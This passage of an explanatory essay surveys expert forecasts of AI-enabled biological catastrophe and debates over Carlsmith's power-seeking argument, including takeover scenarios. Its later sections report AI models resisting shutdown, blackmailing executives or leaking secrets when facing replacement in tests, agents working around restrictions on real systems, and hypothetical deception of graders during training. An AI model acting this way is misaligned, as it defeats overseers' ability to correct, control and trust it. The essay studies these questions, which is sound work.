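The Delphi panel's higher figure, 21 per cent for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, describes a different kind of event from these forecasts. Its threshold was a million deaths, ten times that of the epidemic forecasts, but financial losses and harm to democracy also counted. The epidemic forecasts cover only deaths from disease, and they include epidemics in which AI played no part. The institute also counts laboratory accidents as human-caused. The rise from 1.5 to 7.3 per cent is therefore a better guide to what AI might add than the 7.3 per cent itself. The 62 per cent that the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts gave to an AI-driven disaster by 2050 is even less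 comparable, because 50 deaths were enough to qualify.

An expert who gives a 7.3 per cent chance to an epidemic with 100,000 deaths should give no higher chance to one with a million. If that expert also accepted the Delphi figure of 21 per cent, they would have to attribute most of it to something other than human-caused epidemics.

### An ability that arrived years early

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so on the Virology Capabilities Test. By then, AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, which was another ability in the scenarios.

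The experts would not necessarily forecast 1.5 per cent a year now. An expert who expected the ability after 2030, and had to imagine it by early 2026, was also imagining much faster AI progress than she thought likely. Part of her higher number may reflect that faster progress in general. Once a model had passed the test, she might also have decided that the test was a poorer sign of danger than she had believed.

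A later survey suggests that something like this happened. The institute began work on it in August 2025, four months after o3's result, and asked a different group to forecast almost the same event for 2028. The median forecast was again 0.3 per cent, without the fivefold increase that the earlier answers implied. By then AI companies had introduced some of the safeguards that the experts thought would help, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind about the test.

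### Predictions of the Active Site trial

The later survey tested whether forecasters could predict the result of the Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who each predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

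| Median prediction | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept this order more than three-quarters of the time.

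The superforecasters did better than the virologists mainly because they expected few novices to succeed. They were no better at predicting the effect of AI. Their median prediction was twice as high with AI as without it, and the virologists' was only a third higher, but in the trial the AI group did slightly worse than the group without AI. The virologists erred mainly by overestimating what untrained people could learn in eight weeks, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their own skills were to acquire.

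In the earlier study, forecasters greatly underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but in this one they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Both errors would make sense if forecasters expected test scores and practical help to rise together more closely than they have so far.

Predicting a trial well doesn't prove that someone can predict epidemics, and there have been too few human-caused epidemics to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that expert forecasts are also an uncertain standard for judging whether AI systems could stand in for human forecasters, because groups of experts differ so much.

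### How the trial changed the forecasts

Respondents estimated the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before they learned the result, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave a median risk estimate of 0.18 per cent. Their answers also varied widely, with the middle half between 0.01 and 0.725 per cent. Evidently, people who judged novices' abilities equally well could still disagree about the other factors that determine the risk.

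Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six had lowered their forecast, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The middle half of the forecasts also fell within a much narrower range. Parry and colleagues take this narrowing as a sign of greater consensus, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may only have moved towards the group.

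The respondents also made forecasts for 2028 based on possible results of a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median forecast was 0.7 per cent, or about 3.5 per cent over five years. The median was 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent did.

These three numbers roughly fit a simple model in which 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3 per cent come from sources that novices' skill doesn't affect, such as states, trained scientists and accidents, and the other 0.1 rises in proportion to novices' success. Multiplying their success by five would then give 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 per cent, and multiplying it by ten would give 1.2 per cent. The respondents may not have reasoned this way, but their answers imply that novices account for a minority of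 the risk today and would account for most of it if AI made them much more capable.

They did not expect that soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7 per cent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030. Parry and colleagues wonder whether progress will exceed these predictions, as it did with written tests.

### Disagreement between individual specialists

Two specialists can give very different estimates, which a median does not show. In March and April 2025, before publishing his model of attacks by individuals and very small groups, Righetti had six specialists and five superforecasters make their own estimates of the quantities in the model. He chose the specialists partly because their published views differed, and advised everyone to spend about five hours on the estimates.

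Each reviewer gave a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. For several quantities, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The median specialist thought the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario, with a range of 0.08 to 4.3 per cent for the second figure. Righetti's estimate rose further, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, largely because he thought AI would enable 981,000 people to make a known virus, whereas the median specialist thought 350,000.

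Uncertainty was greater about consequences than about skills. The typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for the expected deaths.

The reviewers disagreed about who is likely to become an extremist as well as about the effect of AI. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become extremists, for example because they tend to have more successful careers, and two argued the opposite. One thought that cuts to American science funding might make radicalisation more likely. One reviewer did not see AI "solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people think. Better tests of AI models would do little to settle the disagreement about who becomes an extremist.

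The similar medians in these three studies are weaker confirmation than they seem because the studies involved some of the same people. Righetti was an author of the 2025 study, Williams helped run Righetti's survey, and the superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model had all taken part in the earlier study.

### Language models or design tools

Specialists also disagree about which kind of AI to worry about. *Anonymous answers*, published in 2024 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains interviews with twelve people who work on biosecurity in governments, foundations, universities and companies. The interviews took place about a year before publication, so they reflect opinion from when chatbots were much weaker.

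One expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat and dismissed fears about language models as science fiction, but was concerned that biological design tools might produce dangerous sequences that DNA companies would not recognise. Another was most worried that chatbots would tell attackers what questions to ask, since most people who want to do harm don't know how to think about a biological weapon as a whole. A third, who had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, found the discussion of AI too alarmist but conceded that some of the new tools were powerful and spreading quickly.

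In March 2025, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, an assessment of AI tools for biological design. The committee found that the tools could already design toxins, but that the harm from these would probably remain local. The tools had limited ability to make an existing pathogen more dangerous. None could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data sufficient to train such a tool. Someone would also still have to produce and test any design in a laboratory.

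Research soon made part of that finding out of date. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI-designed viruses, which made news in August 2026, had first appeared in a preprint nearly a year earlier, about six months after the committee's report. These viruses infect bacteria, so they don't refute the committee's doubts about designing a virus that could cause a pandemic. But the committee had recommended that officials assess the risk of weapons if AI models could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, and the Stanford work comes close to meeting that condition.

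The committee's advice to watch for new datasets may stay useful longer than its description of the tools. It argued that a model can't learn to predict how easily a virus spreads until someone has collected suitable data, so new datasets would give early warning. Interviews with specialists up to April 2026, reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), support the committee's view that progress has limits. The specialists describe steady refinement rather than a fundamental change, and say models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. However, they think that over the next two to five years, automated cycles of design, experiment and retraining could remove the need for laboratory expertise.

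### Novices or states

Part of the disagreement about tools is over which attackers to worry about, though some specialists worry about both novices and states. One of the anonymous experts thought AI would give lone attackers access to instructions, as the internet did but far more powerfully, and would let states enhance pathogens in more sophisticated ways.

The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes broad agreement that AI is changing biological risk. Several participants stressed the danger from a wider range of users, and others stressed the danger from sophisticated groups. Some cautioned that it is hard to say how quickly AI would give either of them real uplift, because the work takes practical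 skill, experimental results vary and the data are poor.

Specialists still disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely on it too much. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can acquire some difficult skills, but it is only indirect evidence about biology because living organisms are harder to work with than chemicals.

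At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, ran an exercise that asked senior leaders to respond to a fictional pandemic engineered by an extremist group with AI's help. The scenario involved more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. In their report on the exercise, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran call such misuse "a plausible near-term risk" and write that technical and counter-terrorism experts found the scenario deeply concerning.

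The exercise could test how leaders would respond, but not how likely the attack was, because the organisers had decided in advance that it would succeed. Its imaginary death toll was 600 times the threshold of 100,000 deaths used in the 2025 forecasts. The median expert in those forecasts put the chance of any human-caused epidemic reaching that threshold at 0.3 per cent a year. A specialist could call the exercise's scenario plausible and still think it far less likely than that.

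### AI or other causes

Some specialists think other biological dangers deserve more attention than AI-assisted terrorism. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, told Axios that he worries most about an accidental release from a weapons programme. A former US health official pointed out that the number of laboratories doing risky research has grown regardless of AI. American intelligence agencies believe that China, North Korea and Russia can probably still produce and use traditional biological weapons.

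These dangers are partly linked to AI. The same former official said AI helps people with limited experience carry out experiments, which could lead to more accidents as well as more attacks. Jha accepts that making a weapon involves many barriers but asks how likely it is that none of the many people working in the area will succeed within five years.

The anonymous experts disagreed about what this meant for their own work. One said that AI had not significantly changed their priorities, because the field already needed better control of materials and better preparation for outbreaks of any origin. Another thought that more people should move from other biosecurity work to AI, but worried about losing too many capable colleagues.

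### What the specialists share

The specialists mostly agree that AI increases the risk. 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024) reports that most interviewees accepted that AI poses new risks but differed over how large and how immediate the threat was. The participants in Washington broadly agreed too, although the report on their meeting says that many of the most serious possibilities "remain speculative". Exceptions include the expert who saw no threat from chatbots, though that expert also thought design tools would make DNA screening harder.

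The experts also agree on some safeguards. At least five of the twelve anonymous experts favoured controls on synthetic DNA or other biological materials, including the one who dismissed chatbots and one who feared that AI would greatly accelerate the risk. The Washington participants wanted several layers of defence, including limits on AI models, DNA screening and earlier detection of outbreaks. The National Academies committee called screening an important checkpoint but said the methods needed more research.

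The forecasts help explain why people can agree on safeguards without agreeing on the size of the risk. In the scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, safeguards lowered the median expert's forecast of the annual chance of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. That reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. A sceptic whose probabilities were a tenth as high would still expect the safeguards to save at least 85. That may be enough to justify checks on DNA orders, but not a burdensome restriction on medical research.

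The 0.4 per cent forecast assumes safeguards that are only partly in place. The experts assumed legal requirements on DNA companies across the major economies. In the US, the White House announced a national screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), it requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers, but a government agency still has to develop the standards. The experts also assumed that developers would keep the weights of the most advanced models private, which no general US law requires.

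Specialists also have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. Several people Teran interviewed complained that the field has produced many tests of AI models without first deciding what level of danger should lead to action. Two officials could believe the same forecast of 0.7 per cent a year, and one could call for restrictions on AI models while the other considered the risk worth taking for faster medical research.

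## The argument that AI systems will seek power

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI is that people will build very capable systems with unintended aims, and that these systems will acquire power because power helps with almost any aim. By contrast, an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon without having any aims of its own.

### Why different aims could favour the same means

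Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals. An agent is usually more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more money, computing power and knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed such means in 2014, building on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) applies the claim to AI systems that make plans and understand what power would bring them. If such a system pursues an aim its designers did not intend, he argues, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too. His example is a system meant to supply electricity to two towns that supplies only one during certain storms. This failure could do serious harm without threatening humanity. It would be more worrying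 if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it. A system that resisted would differ from a hazard such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not act to prevent the cleanup.

Simple AI systems have already learned to acquire useful resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The players learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence about advanced systems, because the game was simple and nobody had tried to discourage the behaviour.

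Carlsmith also accepts that instrumental convergence might not hold for real systems. Developers penalise power-seeking when they see it in training, which might produce systems that never consider it. He suspects such systems would be hard to produce, because they would have to ignore a useful option that they understand. Other critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, point out that many intelligent people have no wish to dominate anyone. Carlsmith agrees that abilities and circumstances matter as well as planning, but he thinks planning and power-seeking are still connected, because even people without ambition care about staying alive and having food and shelter.

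### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
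3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek unintended power in use than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The table gives his probabilities and shows the effect of lowering or raising each one by 15 percentage points, with a maximum of 100. The last column gives the combined forecasts of a group of superforecasters who assessed the same premises in 2023.

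| Premise | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible | 65% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% | 90% |
| Much harder to build them safely | 40% | 25% | 55% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 25% | 55% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
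| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.8% | 18.4% | 0.2% |

Two people who differ by 30 percentage points on most premises, and by 20 on the last, can therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of 23. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, but he did not publish new figures for the individual premises.

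Twelve reviewers of the report disagreed far more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002 per cent, largely because he gave only a 0.1 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, put it above 77 per cent.

Some reviewers thought that dividing the argument into steps makes the estimated risk too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and six premises at 90 per cent each multiply to only 53 per cent. When judging the later premises, people may also fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones have come true. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44 per cent but put the overall risk at 65 per cent. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland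 objects that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right to make one extremely unlikely. If safety needed six independent successes, each with a 90 per cent chance, the risk of failure would be 47 per cent.

Carlsmith tested the effect on himself by reducing the argument to three premises, and again got about 5 per cent. The test is weak because he was already used to the six-premise version. He also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false.

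### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The superforecasters thought the first half of the argument was more likely to be true than Carlsmith did. Their probabilities for its three premises multiply to 42 per cent, twice his 21 per cent. They thought it fairly likely that people would be able to build dangerous systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to build. But they gave only a 5 per cent chance that $1 trillion of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

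Carlsmith reports these results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the project, and his employer paid for it. When asked directly for the overall probability, the superforecasters said 1 per cent, five times the product of their estimates for the separate premises. Multiplying medians may explain part of that gap, but the gap is also what one would expect if people underestimate a risk when they estimate it in steps. The superforecasters also gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrived by 2070.

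Their low figure for the last premise is partly a moral judgement. Someone who thinks a world run by AI systems might be good might not call the loss of human power a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for not deferring to them. He said the arguments in their reviews had not moved him much, though he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate. He had already warned that his friends and colleagues were "heavily selected" for being concerned about the risk, as he was himself. Carlsmith has since left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he helps design the character of its model Claude.

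### Whether AI systems will have aims of their own

Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that plan because such systems are useful. A system that can pursue a goal through many steps can run a project, while one that only answers questions needs a person to run the project. He put the chance that incentives to build planning systems would be weak at 20 per cent, mainly because a collection of specialised tools might do the same work without any one of them planning and understanding the world as a whole.

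Yann LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In his view, humans compete for status because they evolved in social groups, and nobody has a reason to build that drive into a machine. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and they show little interest in dominating one another. He also argues that language models can't truly plan, because they have no adequate model of the physical world, and that they will never lead to human-level intelligence. He expects the systems that do reach it to choose actions that meet objectives engineers write, including guardrails the systems cannot override. Engineers would improve these objectives gradually, as they did when making jet engines safe.

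Geoffrey Hinton replies that an AI system doesn't need a drive to dominate in order to seek power. A system that can set its own intermediate goals will learn that more control helps with nearly all of them. This answers the point about evolution, since the electricity system in Carlsmith's example has no interest in status, but it doesn't show that guardrails will fail. Yoshua Bengio addresses guardrails by comparing rules for AI systems with laws for companies. Companies look for loopholes when enough money is at stake, and an AI system more capable than its designers might find loopholes they had missed.

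LeCun's doubts about language models now look weaker. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, who pioneered training AI systems on human feedback, points to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. LeCun could still be right about the physical world, but a system doesn't need to handle objects to make long plans or break into a computer.

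Bengio agrees with the sceptics that AI can be useful without having aims. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. He fears that companies will build agents anyway because customers want work done for them, so the disagreement about aims is partly about commercial incentives. AI researchers were doubtful about power-seeking in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

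### Whether training will give the intended aims

Developers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims directly, and different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. A system might learn to help people, or it might learn to get high scores from whoever is grading it. Christiano called the second possibility his central worry in a November 2026 lecture, according to Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The two aims would lead to different behaviour once a system could get a high score more easily by deceiving the grader.

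Deception would make the problem much harder to detect. A system with goals its developers did not intend, and which knew they would retrain it if they found out, would have a reason to behave well until it was in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but "fairly specific". The system would have to care about the future beyond its current task, expect to gain from being in use, and avoid detection by people looking for such deception.

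Carlsmith gave a 40 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and several reviewers were more optimistic. Ben Garfinkel, who put the chance at 15 per cent, found it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that nobody could build such capable systems without first understanding how their goals work.

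In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paper clips turns the whole world into paper clips. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system which took instructions so literally would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Businesses test software in minor roles first and withdraw what doesn't work.

The sceptics' answer resolves the concern about a machine that takes its instructions too literally. It is less effective against a system that understands what people want but pursues something else, because that system would pass the early tests. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not give it the aim of winning. The sceptics can fairly reply that this shows only that a bad aim could survive in an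 intelligent system, and that we still don't know how often training would produce such an aim.

Even people who work on the problem disagree about the technical outlook. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Christiano hopes AI systems will themselves find a solution as they improve, which would require people to trust the systems' work on control before knowing how to control them.

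### Whether people could correct or stop them

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that people can control an AI system without relying on it to have the right aims. They distinguish between a system's abilities and its power, meaning what it can change in the world. A system has only the power that people and institutions give it, by connecting it to bank accounts, machinery or other computers. Companies can limit that access, monitor what the system does, require a person's approval for important steps and install automatic cut-outs. Engineers already use such methods to manage aircraft, power stations and networks full of untrustworthy software.

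Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, banks and utilities have regulators, legal liability and old procedures, so an invention can take decades to spread through them. People would learn from small failures along the way. They would also become more capable as AI improves, because they use it too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people's power over nature comes more from technology than from their brains, so people with good AI tools may still be able to match an AI system acting alone.

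This is a strong case, and Carlsmith accepts much of it. He expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Countries built fewer nuclear power stations after accidents, and they have mostly refrained from human cloning. Because of these possibilities, he gave a 35 per cent chance that power-seeking would never cause $1 trillion of damage.

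He sees several ways correction could fail. Safety measures may make a product slower or more expensive, so a cautious company loses business to a careless one. A system with long-term aims might behave well for years because open defiance would be too risky. Automating AI research could also make AI improve so quickly that people would have no time to learn from small failures.

Christiano's takeover scenario depends on that speed. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of AI agents inside a leading company gains effective control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. The scenario avoids the slow institutions on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely, because no hospital or bank would have to adopt the system first.

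Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether a system could become so capable inside a data centre, because persuading officials or running an economy takes knowledge that comes from trying things in the real world, which is slow and visible. Christiano thinks that training in a data centre could be enough. Nobody has observed this happening, so the choice between the two views depends heavily on how far success at tasks done on a computer carries over to everything else. The gap between test scores and laboratory results in biology is one reason to be cautious about assuming that it does. However, that evidence comes from AI advising untrained people, while in Christiano's scenario AI systems act for themselves.

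### Whether failures would grow to a catastrophe

Damage of $1 trillion would be disastrous but not unprecedented. Carlsmith compares it with about six hurricanes like Katrina, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The permanent loss of power by nearly everyone would be far more extreme, so the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that the damage would escalate that far.

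Governments would still have armies, and people could turn off power supplies or destroy data centres. LeCun adds that a rogue system would face other AI systems built to stop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, made a similar argument, and his own estimate of Carlsmith's total was 0.5 per cent.

Carlsmith replies that copies of one system could coordinate better than human groups, and that a system could pay, persuade or threaten people to act for it. It might also leave so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet. He also argues that if out-of-control systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage, people would have shown that they were bad at preventing such failures. This last argument has some force, because the probability of the fifth premise has to be estimated assuming the first four are true. But a disaster can also prompt a response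 that earlier warnings did not. Carlsmith's own estimate implies a 60 per cent chance that people would regain control.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI specialists about many of these disputed points and found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risks of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

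| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI and beyond is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
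| People can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |

The 77 and 43 per cent add up to 120, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Similarly, some AI Impacts respondents wanted more safety research but thought public concern was mistaken.

The averages for each profession suggest that people disagree less about whether AI will seek to preserve itself than about whether anyone could stop it. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.7 on whether AI will develop self-preservation drives, and academics and industry staff both averaged about 3.4. On whether people can always turn AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises follow a similar pattern. However, safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of Field's respondents, or at most ten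 people.

Field argues that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with its terms. His figures on this conflict. His summary states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results give 21 per cent as the share who knew it well or fairly well. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37 per cent knew a little or more. (He also gives the share who wanted researchers to be concerned as both 77 and 78 per cent.)

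Even with the figures corrected, the evidence for his explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave respondents a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. That result doesn't support his explanation, though a few pages may be too little to make up for years of unfamiliarity.

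Field's sample was small, and he recruited part of it through his own contacts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. The finding that beliefs fall into two groups is plausible and matches the public debate, but the percentages are a poor guide to the views of the profession as a whole.

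### Eight weeks of argument

If scepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity, long discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 and released the results in 2024. Eleven concerned and 11 sceptical participants spent eight weeks on reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

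The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their numbers. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), presents the project as a study of the limits of such exercises.

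The 2022 tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four months, neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. One participant later commented under Carlsmith's article that people in their part of the tournament had hardly argued. The smaller project is better evidence because its participants certainly engaged with each other.

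The two sides agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The two sides disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic thought this would happen in 2450.

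The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

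The organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. New lethal technologies and displays of harmful power-seeking would move the sceptics most, while progress in alignment research would have the most effect on the concerned group.

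### What AI models have done so far

More of the evidence the sceptics asked for has appeared since 2025. That year Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers as email assistants at imaginary companies. When a model faced replacement, or learned that its employer's plans conflicted with its assigned goal, it sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets. Models from every developer behaved this way in at least some runs. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

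Researchers worried about takeover interpret these results as an early form of instrumental convergence, because nobody gave the models the goal of self-preservation and it was useful to them only for finishing a task.

Sceptics reply that the tests were contrived. Anthropic's scenario left the model few ways to reach its goal except harmful ones, and a model trained on fiction may just be continuing a story about a threatened machine. Unclear instructions may also explain the shutdown result. Two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated a version of the test and found that the model stopped resisting when they told it that the shutdown took priority over the task. This explanation works well for most of the 79 runs, but not as well for the 7 in which the model had permission to stop and was told to allow the shutdown.

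During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases outside staged tests in which their agents worked around restrictions on real computer systems instead of stopping. Role-play is a less convincing explanation for these cases. A sceptic can still argue that the agents were too persistent in trying to finish their jobs and were not trying to take over anything, and that developers can reduce this fault with better training and tighter permissions, as they would fix any other security problem.

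Both readings may be right about the same event. Instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to want power, only that getting around people is sometimes useful. The incidents support the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about whether failures would grow beyond control, since people noticed these ones and responded. Carlsmith and his critics both expected small failures that people would correct. Failures that recurred after clear instructions and repeated fixes, or that models had hidden, would be better evidence for Carlsmith's argument.

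### Christiano's warning and who has moved

In November 2026 Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and where nobody could stop them any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

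About a week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and Constantin reports that he put it significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows. The one-year and three-year figures are compatible. A steady risk of about 21 per cent a year would reach 50 per cent in three years, but he said much of the danger lies beyond the first year.

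Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said he was speaking as a private citizen. His warning is hard to dismiss because he knows the technology and is willing to criticise companies he knows well, but it is still one person's judgement. The Delphi panel's estimate for misalignment by 2030 was lower, at about 17 per cent, even though it also covered harms far smaller than a takeover.

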